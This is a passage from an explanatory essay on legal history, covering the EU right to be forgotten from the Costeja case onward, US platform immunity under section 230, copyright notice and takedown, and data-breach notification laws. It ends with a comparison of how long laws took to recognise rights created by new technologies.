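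In November 2009 Costeja asked the newspaper to erase his details, since the proceedings had ended years earlier. It refused because the ministry had ordered publication. In February 2010 he asked Google's Spanish subsidiary to remove the links, and it forwarded the request to the parent company in California. On 5 March he complained to Spain's data protection agency about both the newspaper and Google.

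That July, the agency rejected the complaint against the newspaper, which had a legal justification for publishing, but ordered Google to withdraw the data from its index. Google appealed to Spain's National High Court. The appeal depended on what the Directive meant, so in February 2012 the Spanish judges referred the question to the Court of Justice.

The first opinion, by Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen, went against Costeja. An advocate general is an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the Court of Justice of the European Union before its judges decide. According to the Court's summary, *Advocate General Jääskinen considers that search engine service providers are not responsible* (2013), he accepted that Spanish law applied but thought that Google was generally not the "controller" of personal data on the pages it indexed. A controller decides why and how to process personal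 data, and most duties under the Directive fell on controllers. He reasoned that Google had no control over what other people's pages contained, and that its software could not tell personal data from anything else.

Jääskinen also found no general right to be forgotten in the Directive. He argued that if Google were made to suppress lawful information, this would amount to censorship of the publisher by a private company.

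### How the judges reached the opposite result

On 13 May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled largely for Costeja in *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*. The court's reasoning has five main steps.

1. **Google processes personal data.** The Directive defined processing as any operation on personal data, and its examples included collecting, storing, organising and disclosing it. Google does all of these when it indexes a page and shows a link. It makes no difference that someone else has already published the data.
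2. **Google is a controller.** It decides the purposes and means of its own indexing, which is separate from what the newspaper does. A search for a name produces a "structured overview" of a person that no single publisher has put together.
3. **Spanish law applies.** Google Spain only sold advertising, but advertising pays for the search engine and appears on the same page as the results.
4. **Costeja could go straight to Google.** Other websites can easily copy a page, and some publishers are outside the reach of EU law. A newspaper may also be able to rely on an exemption for journalism that a search engine does not appear to have.
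5. **Lawful processing can become unlawful with time.** Accurate data may become irrelevant or excessive for the purpose of the processing. The notices were 16 years old.

The judges then balanced Costeja's interests against other people's. They held that a person's rights override, "as a rule", both the search engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the information through that person's name. The result would be different if the public had a stronger reason to see the information, for example because of the person's role in public life. The person does not have to show that the link causes harm.

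The second step is crucial because if compiling a list of results is an activity of its own, it can be unlawful even when every page on the list is lawful. Jääskinen asked who controls the newspaper's page, while the judges asked who controls the list. The judges' reading fits the Directive's definitions better, but it also makes Google the controller of a vast amount of information about people's health, religion and crimes, which caused trouble later.

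Nobody had legislated on search results in 1995, when, as Jääskinen pointed out, search engines were new and legislators had not foreseen how they would develop. Jay (2013) noted in *EU Court of Justice Advocate-General Issues Opinion in Google Search Case* that the European Commission had already proposed an explicit right to be forgotten, but the judges ruled before it became law. They used the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which had been binding since 2009, to decide how much weight Costeja's interests deserved. The Directive alone might not have produced the same result.

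The judgment specified who must remove what, and when, which proposals for a right to be forgotten had usually not done. Once Costeja had validly objected, Google lost its liberty to list the notices under his name, though *La Vanguardia* could still publish them. "Delisting" is therefore a more accurate name for the right than "forgetting".

### How Google decides a request

Google began taking requests through a web form on 29 May 2014 and had received about 74,000 by the start of July. The procedure is simple for the person asking:

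- The person lists the web addresses that should no longer appear in searches for their name.
- Google's staff review the request and may ask for more information.
- Google emails its decision, with a brief explanation if it refuses.
- A person whose request fails can complain to the national data protection regulator or go to court.

If Google agrees, it removes the link only from searches for that person's name. Someone searching for property auctions in *La Vanguardia* in 1998 could still find the page.

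By 16 February 2025, people had made 1,728,375 requests to delist 6,809,234 web addresses, according to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*. Google had removed 3,028,798 of the links it had finished reviewing, or 51.3 per cent. Fortune (2018) put the share at 43.4 per cent in February 2018, so Google must have removed well over half of the links it reviewed after that, though the totals do not show why. Requests from Poland rose from about 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025, about half of which succeeded, according to Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026).

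Private individuals have made about 91 per cent of delisting requests since January 2016, and politicians and officials less than 2 per cent. But Search Engine Land reported in 2018 that the 1,000 most frequent requesters, mostly law firms and reputation management agencies, accounted for 20.8 per cent of delistings.

Google has removed more links to Mrkoll, a Swedish site that publishes people's personal details, than to any other site. Facebook comes second and a French telephone directory third. None of the ten most affected sites is a newspaper, though these ten account for only about a tenth of all removals.

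Google publishes anonymised examples of its decisions. Four of them show which facts it considers important.

| Country | What the pages contained | Decision | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | A student's use of banned nationalist lyrics on a party invitation, and a court case later dropped | Removed all 12 links | The person was a student at the time and not politically active |
| Croatia | A 2003 news article on a family's living conditions | Removed the link for every relative who asked | Little public interest, and the time that had passed |
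| Bulgaria | A politician's allegedly illegal professional practice | Kept all 11 links | The person's current public role |
| Belgium | A 2006 conviction for rape and sexual abuse | Kept four links and asked for more information on a fifth | The severity of the crime, the sentence and the time since it ended |

In October 2026 a Milan court found Google's explanations inadequate, in a collective action brought by members of Algopolio, an Italian digital rights association. Google relied too heavily on standardised, automated replies, the court found, according to Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*. It gave the company until 15 November to let people submit supporting documents and to give understandable reasons for refusals. Someone who does not know why Google refused can hardly prepare a good complaint to the regulator. A Google spokesperson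 told Sky TG24, in *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026), that dedicated teams examine each case meticulously and that the company would appeal.

### Sensitive data, borders and proof

The GDPR replaced the Directive in May 2018. Its Article 17, "Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')", covers organisations of every kind. It lists the grounds for erasure, such as data that is no longer necessary, and exempts processing that is necessary for freedom of expression and information. A separate article made it easier to object to processing. The organisation must now usually show compelling grounds to continue, whereas the Directive required the person objecting to show compelling grounds.

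Two judgments of 24 September 2019 dealt with problems that the Costeja ruling had left unresolved. The first concerned four people in France who had asked Google, without success, to remove links. One was a woman in politics whom a satirical photomontage linked romantically to a mayor, according to European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019). Another was a man convicted of sexually assaulting children. EU law prohibits processing data about matters such as religion, health or sex life unless an exception applies, and it restricts processing data about crimes. If Google had the same duties as any other controller, it would arguably have been breaking the law every time it indexed a page on these subjects.

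The judges avoided this by holding that the prohibition applies to a search engine only when someone asks for a link's removal. Google must then consider whether the link is strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information. The judges also created a duty that does not appear in the text of the Directive. If Google keeps links to reports of criminal proceedings, it must arrange the results so that, taken together, they reflect the current legal position. Reports of an acquittal, for example, should come before reports of the original charge.

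The second judgment concerned whether search engines must delist links worldwide. In 2015 the French regulator told Google to remove links from every version of its search engine. Google refused, and in March 2016 the regulator fined it €100,000, according to SCL's *CJEU rules search engines do not have to carry out global de-referencing* (2019). The Court of Justice of the European Union (2019) sided mostly with Google. It ruled that a search engine must delist links on its versions for all EU countries and discourage people in the EU from using a non-EU version to find them. It does not have to delist them worldwide, because many countries don't recognise this right and others balance privacy and access to information differently. The judges did not bar a national regulator or court from ordering worldwide delisting in a particular case. France's highest administrative court cancelled the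 fine in 2020.

Costeja had never disputed that the notices were accurate. In December 2022 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a couple connected with a group of investment companies said that critical articles on an American website were inaccurate. The judges held that a person asking Google to remove a link must provide evidence that the information, or a part of it that is not minor, is manifestly inaccurate. The person does not need to win a case against the publisher first, and Google does not have to investigate the facts itself. If the evidence falls short, Google may keep the link, and the person can go to a regulator or court.

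This division of labour is sensible, but it favours people who can document their claims. A company director can produce audited accounts, while someone falsely accused of bullying at school may have no evidence to send.

### Should a company be weighing these interests?

Jääskinen's complaint about private censorship is still the main objection to the right. He also warned that Google might remove every link people complained about, or get more requests than it could handle. Neither has happened. Google refuses to delist almost half of the links it reviews, and it has kept up with well over a million requests.

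But a refusal rate does not show that Google refuses the right requests. In 2015, 80 academics asked search engines to release more data about how they decide. In response, *Five years of the right to be forgotten*, a study by Google staff, gave more detail about who was asking and for what, but outsiders still can't check individual decisions.

Defenders of the system reply that Google makes only the first decision, since regulators and courts can overrule it, and that regulators could not quickly handle the millions of links they would otherwise receive. This is a good reply for people who want links removed, but a much weaker one for everyone else. Google must consider the public's interest in a link, but a searcher who never learns that the link existed cannot complain, and a publisher has no general right to a place in the results. Google therefore has a duty to protect searchers that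 hardly anyone can enforce.

In 2015, Google's advisory council recommended that Google notify publishers about removals and that publishers be able to challenge them. Regulators have resisted notification because telling a website owner which page Google has delisted can reveal who requested the removal. In 2020, the Swedish regulator fined Google partly for notifying website owners in this way.

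Some lawyers think the balance was wrong from the start. The barrister Guy Vassall-Adams objected that most of what people publish online serves no specific public interest and should not need to. *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*, by the London barristers' chambers 5RB, notes that the judges gave no detailed guidance on how to weigh the public's right to see the complete record. The ruling's phrase "as a rule" favours removal. But Google has granted and refused requests in nearly equal numbers, which suggests that the ruling favours removal less than critics feared, though many refusals have technical causes, such as duplicate web addresses.

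### Does delisting damage public memory?

Critics also worry that delisting erodes the historical record. Supporters answer that the page stays online, and that a historian can find it through the newspaper's archive or by searching for the event. This works for a historian who already knows about the event, but it doesn't help much when a person's name is the only clue, as it often is when journalists start looking into someone.

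The exception for public figures covers most of the obvious cases, such as the Bulgarian politician's. But Google assesses a person's role when the request arrives. A private person could get a link removed and stand for parliament ten years later, when voters would have more reason to see it.

Costeja's own case shows that the balance can also shift toward keeping links. His lawsuit made his debts famous, and he later asked for the removal of links to commentary about the case. In 2015 the Spanish regulator refused, because the public by then had a strong interest in it.

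### The same search engine in America

Google offers much the same search engine in the United States, where a law like the European one would probably be unconstitutional. The Supreme Court has held since 1975 that states cannot punish the press for accurately reporting information from public court records. Courts would find it hard to treat an official auction notice differently.

American judges used to be less strict. In 1971 California's highest court let a man sue *Reader's Digest* for naming him in an article about a truck hijacking he had committed eleven years earlier. He had since reformed, and his daughter and friends had not known about the crime. In 2004 the same court concluded that U.S. Supreme Court decisions had ruled out such claims when the facts came from public court records.

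American and European law also treat search results differently. In March 2014, two months before the Costeja judgment, a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit by democracy activists who accused the Chinese search engine Baidu of hiding their writings. He treated Baidu's choice of results as protected speech, comparable to a newspaper editor's choice of stories. In 2012, Google had commissioned a paper that made a similar argument, while telling the Spanish courts that it did not control the personal data it indexed. These positions are compatible, since a company can control its ranking without controlling the pages it ranks. But the American argument relies on the same activity that made Google a data controller under European law.

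Other countries are still deciding whether people have this right. Canada's privacy commissioner recommended that Google delist articles about a criminal charge that prosecutors had dropped. The person charged reported social stigma, lost job opportunities and a physical assault (Karadeglija, *Google sued by Canada’s privacy watchdog over ‘right to be forgotten’*, 2026). Google refused, and in August 2026 the commissioner asked the Federal Court to order it to comply (The Canadian Press, *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court*, 2026). The Spanish agency was able to issue such an order itself in 2010.

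In India, a Delhi High Court judge ordered search engines on 29 May 2026 to remove certain court records from the results of searches for people's names (Srivastava, *Right to be forgotten*). The legal database Indian Kanoon has challenged the ruling (Thapliyal, 2026, *Right To Be Forgotten*). Much of its content is court judgments, which normally name the people involved.

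## How did the internet settle who must remove content and report stolen data?

In the early 1990s, Americans were posting messages on bulletin boards run by companies such as CompuServe and Prodigy. Unlike Costeja, who knew who had published the notices about his debts, people harmed by these messages often didn't know who had written them. The company running the board was often the only party they could find. It could delete a message in moments, but it was unclear whether the law required it to.

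### CompuServe and Prodigy

American libel law already treated publishers and distributors differently. A newspaper could be liable for a libel even if nobody there had noticed it, while a bookshop was liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what a book contained.

CompuServe's subscribers could read Rumorville, a daily newsletter of gossip about journalism. A competitor, Skuttlebut, sued the newsletter's author and CompuServe over disparaging remarks. The Digital Media Law Project's *Cubby v. Compuserve* (2007) explains that the author uploaded each issue directly to CompuServe's computers, so the company had no opportunity to read it first. In October 1991 a federal judge in New York dismissed the claims against CompuServe. He compared it to a library or newsstand and found that it had not known about the remarks.

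The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the ruling. In *The CompuServe Case* (1992), EFF lawyer Mike Godwin expected the ruling to protect services where users post freely, but added that "this excludes Prodigy".

Prodigy marketed itself as a family-oriented online service and compared itself to a newspaper. It had content guidelines, software that screened messages for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" who could delete posts. In October 1994, an unknown user wrote on its "Money Talk" board that Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage, and its president, Daniel Porush, had committed fraud in a share offering. The brokerage and Porush sued Prodigy for $200 million. Prodigy argued that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand.

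On 24 May 1995, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, New York trial judge Justice Ain (1995) held that Prodigy was a publisher. He agreed that bulletin boards should generally count as distributors, but found that Prodigy had made a "conscious choice" to gain the benefits of editorial control. He presumed that customers who wanted a family service would pay enough to cover the extra legal risk.

The two rulings together suggested that an online service could reduce its liability by not reviewing the content it carried. Neither bound other courts, since both came from trial judges. Stratton Oakmont dropped its suit that October after Prodigy offered a qualified apology, and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to have the ruling overturned, according to RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995). Ain let the ruling stand anyway. Porush pleaded guilty to securities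 fraud in 1999, so the anonymous user's warning may well have had merit.

### Congress chooses immunity

Representative Christopher Cox told the House that the Prodigy ruling was "backward", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*. On 4 August 1995, 72 days after the ruling, the House took up an amendment by Cox and Ron Wyden. The amendment became section 230 of the Communications Act the following February.

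Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It also protects a service from liability for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. Congress wanted to encourage services to moderate, but it did not require them to remove anything in return for the immunity. The law, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, makes exceptions for federal crimes, intellectual property and communications privacy, and since 2018 for some sex-trafficking claims.

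The law's basic principle, according to Cox (2020), is that people are liable for illegal content they create. Platforms are liable only if they helped develop it. This works reasonably well when the person harmed can find the creator.

On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" at the Seattle phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who needed to keep the number because he ran a business from home. Zeran called AOL that day, and an employee promised to remove the post, but more advertisements followed. By 30 April he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. After an Oklahoma City radio station read out the first advertisement, he was inundated with death threats.

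Zeran argued that once he had told AOL about the hoax, it had a duty to remove the posts promptly, tell subscribers that they were false and screen for new ones. A federal appeals court rejected these claims in *Zeran v. America Online* (Wilkinson, 1997). It reasoned that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so section 230 protected AOL even after it knew about the hoax. The court also reasoned that if a complaint could make a service liable, the service would have to investigate each one quickly and decide whether the post was libellous, and deleting the post would always be safer, whether or not it was true.

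Wilkinson added that the person who wrote the posts would not escape accountability. Zeran could in principle sue the hoaxer, but nobody had identified that person, and Zeran said that AOL had not kept adequate records of its users. He also sued the radio station and lost.

*Zeran v. AOL* (1998), an article in the *Journal of Internet Law*, argued that the court was wrong to remove distributor liability as well. Cox's favorable remarks about the CompuServe ruling give this argument some support. That ruling protected a service that did not know about a libel but left open a claim against one that did. Other courts still followed Wilkinson's broad reading. By 2019 one federal judge was complaining that the immunity covered activities "undreamt of in 1996", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024).

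### The immunity in 2026

Recent plaintiffs have tried to avoid section 230 by suing over a platform's design. In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health. Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Meta has also asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling that let the state's attorney general pursue similar claims (MediaPost, *Meta To SCOTUS*, 2026).

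On 10 August 2026 a federal appeals court in California held that section 230 is a defence to liability and does not protect a company from being sued. If a trial judge refuses to dismiss a case under section 230, the company must usually wait until the case ends to appeal. *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (Techdirt, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 suits against social media companies can proceed, and argues that early dismissal was the law's main benefit. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, expects smaller services to delete users' posts to avoid legal costs. That seems likely in some cases, although trial judges can still dismiss weak claims early.

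Congress has considered narrower changes. One bipartisan bill in Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* would let victims sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly host child sexual abuse material.

### Notice and takedown

Section 230 did not change copyright law, so online services still faced claims over what their users copied. In 1993 a federal judge held a bulletin board operator liable for *Playboy* photographs that users had uploaded, even though the operator said he had not known about them. Later courts asked who had caused the copying and usually decided it was the user, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?* explains. A service could still be liable if it contributed to infringement it knew about.

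In 1998 film and music companies wanted Congress to ban tools for breaking copy protection, and telephone and internet companies wanted it to limit their liability. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act did both. Its section 512 protects a company that hosts users' material from paying damages for the users' infringements. To qualify, the host must register an agent to receive complaints, have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, and remove infringing material promptly once it knows about it or receives a valid notice. It does not have to search for infringements.

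The case of Stephanie Lenz, a mother in Pennsylvania, shows how the procedure works.

1. In February 2007 Lenz put a 29-second video on YouTube of her toddler dancing to a Prince song.
2. On 4 June, Universal, which managed Prince's copyrights, sent YouTube a notice. A valid notice identifies the work and the infringing material, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unlawful.
3. YouTube removed the video the next day and told Lenz.
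4. Lenz sent a counter-notice, but left out a required statement under penalty of perjury. She sent a valid one on 27 June, after finding a lawyer. A counter-notice must give the user's name and address and accept that a federal court can hear the dispute.
5. The host then has to restore the material between 10 and 14 business days later, unless the complainant has sued the user. Universal had not, and the video was back by mid-July.

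If YouTube had ignored Universal's notice, it would have lost its protection for that video. It would not automatically have been liable, because it could still have argued that Lenz's use was lawful. In Hohfeld's terms, section 512 gives a host a conditional immunity, and the host is at liberty not to meet the conditions. But damages can reach $150,000 for a wilfully infringed work, and a video of a toddler dancing was worth almost nothing to YouTube, so it had little reason to take the risk.

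The procedure therefore favours removal, and sending a careless notice has few consequences for the sender. Lenz sued Universal for misrepresentation. In 2015 an appeals court held that copyright owners must consider whether a use is lawful before they complain, but that an honest belief that it is unlawful is enough, even if unreasonable. The following year Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield published a study of a sample drawn from more than 108 million takedown requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About one request in 25 targeted material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work, and more than a quarter of requests raised other doubts about their validity. Their interviews suggested that few users send counter-notices. Most people whose home videos are removed do not have a lawyer working for free, as Lenz did.

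### Europe's single rule

An English court had decided a case much like Zeran's before the EU legislated. In January 1997 someone posing as Laurence Godfrey, a physics lecturer, posted an obscene message to an internet discussion group. Godfrey faxed Demon Internet, which carried the group, to ask it to remove the message. Demon left it up for about ten more days, until it expired. In 1999 the High Court held that Demon had no defence for the period after the fax, and the company later paid Godfrey £15,000 and his legal costs.

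The EU applied a similar idea to every kind of illegal content in its Electronic Commerce Directive of June 2000. A host was not liable for users' material if it did not know that the material was illegal, or if it removed the material promptly after finding out. AOL would probably have lost its protection under this rule if it had left the T-shirt posts online after Zeran's calls. Member states could not impose a general duty to monitor users. Some American states have wanted such a duty, and in July 2026 a court blocked a Texas law that required platforms to monitor and filter content, according to *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas Is Marred* (Calvert, 2026).

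The Directive did not specify what a notice had to contain or give users a right to a counter-notice. A host that received a vague complaint had to guess whether it counted as knowledge of illegal content, and the safest choice was to delete the material.

The Digital Services Act of 2022, which has applied in full since February 2024, kept the knowledge rule and added duties that regulators can enforce:

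- Every host must have an easy way to report illegal content, and must tell users why it has removed or restricted their material.
- A host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must inform the police or judicial authorities.
- Platforms, except small ones, must let users appeal, first to the company and then to an independent dispute body.
- Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, try to reduce them and pay for independent audits.

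Under the Act, a host also does not lose its protection merely because it looks for illegal content in good faith, which was Prodigy's problem in 1995.

A company that breaks the Digital Services Act can be fined up to six per cent of its worldwide turnover. The European Commission imposed the first fine in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for misleading account verification and poor access to data. Earlier laws mostly gave hosts a reason to remove material, but under the Act a host can break the law by ignoring a user's appeal, even if it was right to remove the post.

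### A duty to tell people about stolen data

Unlike a libellous post, which the victim can usually find online, data theft may go unnoticed until a stranger borrows money in the victim's name. On 5 April 2002 an intruder got into a payroll database at a data centre run by the state of California. The database held the names and Social Security numbers of about 265,000 state employees, including legislators. No law required the state to tell the people affected, and it did so about two weeks after staff discovered the intrusion on 7 May.

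California passed a breach-notice law that September, and it took effect on 1 July 2003. It covered state agencies and anyone doing business in California. An organisation had to notify residents "without unreasonable delay" if it reasonably believed an unauthorised person had acquired their names together with certain other details, such as a Social Security number or a bank account number with its password. The police could ask it to wait. The duty applied even if the organisation had not been careless, but it did not cover encrypted data. Injured customers could sue businesses for damages. Since January 2026 businesses have generally had 30 days to send the notices.

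The law became famous in February 2005 through ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that sold files on people to insurers, employers and others. Criminals posing as small businesses had opened accounts and bought data from it. ChoicePoint first notified about 35,000 people in California, the only state with such a law. After attorneys general in other states protested, it notified about 110,000 people in the rest of the country.

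Legislators in other states had learned from the ChoicePoint breach that their residents would not necessarily hear about one. More than twenty states passed notice laws in 2005. South Dakota and Alabama were the last states to pass one, in March 2018, six months after the credit bureau Equifax disclosed a breach that affected about 147 million people. Congress never passed a general law, but businesses with customers in several states have to comply with each of those states' laws.

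### Did the notices reduce identity theft?

The states adopted their laws at different times, so researchers can compare changes in identity theft between states with and without them. In 2011, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to make this comparison, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. Breaches caused at most about 35 per cent of identity thefts with a known origin, so the laws probably reduced identity theft as a whole by closer to two per cent.

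In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2022), Aniket Kesari applied a newer statistical method to more years of the same complaints. He found little effect from laws that only required companies to tell consumers, or from letting consumers sue. Laws that also required companies to notify a state regulator reduced reports of identity theft by about 10 per cent. Laws with no exemption for low-risk breaches seemed to increase reports by about 4 per cent, perhaps because people who get too many letters stop reading them. Both studies rely on victims who chose to complain. A breach notice may prompt more victims to complain, which would hide some of the laws' benefit.

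A small effect is not surprising, because people who receive a breach letter must do most of the work of protecting themselves. In many states people had to pay to freeze their credit files until Congress made freezes free in 2018. The laws may have done more by giving companies a reason to encrypt their data, but that is harder to measure. Under the EU's GDPR, an organisation must normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

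### Who could act most cheaply

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should often bear its cost, even if someone else was more to blame. Most of these laws follow a similar logic. YouTube had done nothing wrong when Lenz uploaded her video, but it could delete the video. California's data centre was the victim of a crime, but it knew whose records the intruder had reached.

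| Law | What sets the duty off | What the company must do | What happens if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230, 1996 | Nothing | Nothing | It keeps its immunity |
| US copyright law, 1998 | A valid notice, or knowledge | Remove the material, and restore it after a counter-notice | It loses its protection |
| EU Directive, 2000 | Knowledge of illegal content | Remove the material | It loses its protection |
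| Digital Services Act, 2022 | A notice, a removal or the platform's size | Decide, give reasons, hear appeals and assess risks | A regulator can fine it |
| California breach law, in force 2003 | Discovering a breach | Tell the people affected | Injured customers can sue |

Under American copyright law, the copyright owner looks for infringing copies online, because it knows what it owns, and notifies the host. The host removes them, and the user who posted them can object if the complaint is mistaken. Congress has since used notice and removal for intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes.

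Section 230 does not fit the pattern. AOL could have removed the T-shirt advertisements more easily than anyone else, but Congress left it free to do nothing. A company could ignore a libel complaint but risked damages if it ignored a copyright complaint about a song, even though the same servers held both. This difference is good evidence for Jones's argument that American law on new technologies did not have to follow from the technologies' essential qualities.

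The best defence of this difference is that judging a post can take much more work than deleting it. Prodigy could hardly have investigated whether Stratton Oakmont was a fraud. But finding out that Zeran was not selling T-shirts required much less investigation, and section 230 still protected AOL. Wilkinson thought that the number of posts would make handling complaints an "impossible burden". Google has since handled copyright complaints about billions of links in its search results, largely with software. Wilkinson seems to have underestimated how many complaints a large company could process, but the many doubtful copyright notices suggest that he was right to worry about lawful material being removed.

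## How long did recognition take, and what triggered it?

Congress gave online services immunity from libel suits within nine months of the Prodigy ruling, while British authors got a copyright statute about 260 years after Gutenberg. The table compares these two cases with the other main rights and duties. The lag for photography starts at the Kodak's American launch, and the lags for ship's radio and computers start at early commercial use.

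| Right or duty | Public availability | First articulate claim | First binding recognition | Lag in years | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' copyright, Britain | About 1450 | 1704 | 1710 | About 260 | Lapse of the Licensing Act, 1695 |
| Composers' right over mechanical recordings, US | By 1888 | By 1888 | 1909 | At least 21 | *White-Smith* ruling, 1908 |
| Names and pictures in advertising, New York | 1888 | 1890 | 1903 | 15 | *Roberson* ruling, 1902 |
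| Privacy in general, Georgia | 1888 | 1890 | 1905 | 17 | Pavesich's suit over an advertisement |
| One's own likeness, Germany | 1888 | Unclear | 1907 | 19 | Photographs of Bismarck's body, 1898 |
| Private information, England | 1888 | By 1990 | 2004 | 116 | Campbell's suit, after the Human Rights Act 1998 |
| Constant radio watch on ships, US | 1900 | By 1911 | 1912 | 12 | Sinking of the *Titanic*, 1912 |
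| A judge's permission for telephone taps, US | 1878 | By 1928 | 1967 | 89 | Katz's appeal |
| Limits on telephone taps, Britain | 1879 | By 1979 | 1985 | 106 | European ruling for Malone, 1984 |
| Data protection, Hesse | 1951 | By 1969 | 1970 | 19 | Plans for government computing centres, 1969 |
| Rights over federal records, US | 1951 | By 1973 | 1974 | 23 | Watergate |
| Immunity for online services, US | By 1991 | 1995 | 1996 | At least 5 | Prodigy ruling, 1995 |
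| Removal of infringing copies after notice, US | By 1991 | Unclear | 1998 | At least 7 | Bargain between industries |
| Notice of data breaches, California | 1951 | By 2002 | 2002 | 51 | Theft of state payroll data, 2002 |
| Delisting, EU | 1998 | 2010 | 2014 | 16 | Costeja's complaint, 2010 |

Some of the recognition dates are debatable. In 1934, for example, Congress forbade people to intercept and reveal telephone calls. Counting that narrower duty would cut the American telephone lag from 89 years to 56.

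### The choice of starting date

New York's privacy statute of 1903 came 15 years after the Kodak and 64 years after the daguerreotype (1839), the first widely used kind of photograph. It also came 13 years after Warren and Brandeis's article, but that figure measures how long an argument took to succeed, not a recognition lag.

The best starting date depends on the wrong. 1839 makes more sense if the wrong was losing control of a portrait, while 1888 is better if it was a stranger taking the picture. Dumas won a case of the first kind in France 21 years before the Kodak existed. Neither date fits Abigail Roberson's case well, because she objected to 25,000 printed advertisements. Cheap picture printing may have mattered more to her case than any camera.

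The choice of starting date can reverse a comparison between technologies. The five early data protection laws arrived 19 to 27 years after the first commercial computers. New York's law took less time than any of them if we count from the Kodak, but more than twice as long as the slowest if we count from the daguerreotype.

Comparisons between countries are more reliable than the lags themselves because they don't depend on the start date, as long as the technology reached both countries at about the same time, as cameras roughly did. Moving the start for photography from 1888 to 1839 adds 49 years to every lag, so England is still 101 years behind New York.

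Delisting was recognised in 2014, 16 years after Google's founding but only four years after Costeja's complaint. For part of those 16 years, the notices about his debts existed only on paper, so he had nothing to complain about. 2014 is the better end date because until then nobody could be confident of winning such a case. It is arguable, though, because the judges were interpreting a Directive from 1995, and on a strict view the right is three years older than Google.

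Jones observes that anything can count as new or old, depending on how closely one looks. Printing is an extreme example. Bi Sheng invented movable type in China some four hundred years before Gutenberg. Counting from his lifetime would give British authors a lag of more than 650 years, which is correct but doesn't help explain how quickly the British Parliament acted.

### Five kinds of trigger

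Most of the triggers in the table belong to one of five kinds:

- a disaster or scandal with visible victims, such as the *Titanic*, Watergate or the California payroll theft
- a court's refusal that provoked a legislature, as in *Roberson* and *White-Smith*
- the lapse of an old regime, which happened only with the Licensing Act
- an organised industry, such as the film, music and telephone companies behind the 1998 copyright law
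- an existing law open to extension, which Pavesich, Katz, Campbell and Costeja all relied on

The categories overlap. The Statute of Anne followed a lapse, but an organised industry had petitioned for it. The Prodigy ruling and the European judgment for Malone are close to the second kind, in which a court refuses someone a right, but the Prodigy ruling exposed a company to liability and the Malone judgment condemned a government's practice. Hesse fits none of the categories, because its legislators were reacting to their own government's plans.

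Official studies may be a separate kind of trigger. The National Research Council's *Engaging Privacy and Information Technology in a Digital Age* (2007) traces two American laws of 1988 to reports by government research and audit agencies. One law regulated the comparison of files held by different agencies, and the other restricted lie-detector tests at work. The reports appeared in a decade when the public was relatively calm about privacy.

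### Does the kind of trigger predict the speed?

The kind of trigger did not determine how long recognition took, since lags varied widely even among laws with the same kind of trigger. Where courts extended existing law, the lag was 16 years for delisting, 17 in Georgia, 89 for American telephone taps and 116 in England.

The date of the technology is a better guide to the timing of legal recognition for the five data protection laws, which had five different triggers but arrived within eight years of one another. It works badly for photography, where recognition came 15 to 116 years after the Kodak camera, even excluding France.

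The intervals are much more uniform when counted from the trigger. Congress acted 99 days after the *Titanic* sank, and California about five months after the payroll theft. Legislatures also acted within about a year of *Roberson*, *White-Smith*, the Prodigy ruling and the European judgment for Malone. These cases don't by themselves show that a disaster or an unwelcome ruling generally produces a law within about a year.

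But this pattern comes partly from how historians find triggers, which is by starting with a law that passed and looking back. Starting with the court refusals and looking forward gives a different picture:

- Composers waited 21 years after the federal ruling of 1888 on perforated music.
- New York's legislature did not act after the state's highest court rejected the Schuyler family's claim in 1895.
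- Congress took six years to respond to *Olmstead*.
- Parliament took six years to act after English judges turned away Malone in 1979, and eight after they turned away Kaye in 1990.
- The London booksellers lost in 1774 and never got the statute they asked for.

The time from scandal to law also varied. The German legislature took about nine years to pass a law after the Bismarck break-in, and the French parliament took almost four after the newspaper story about SAFARI.

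Whether a proposal already existed seems to have mattered more than what kind of event triggered recognition. The two-operator bill had been in the Senate for four months when the *Titanic* sank. Congress had been considering bills for composers since 1906, and the HEW committee had published its code more than a year before Nixon resigned. The French, by contrast, had to begin drafting after SAFARI became public.

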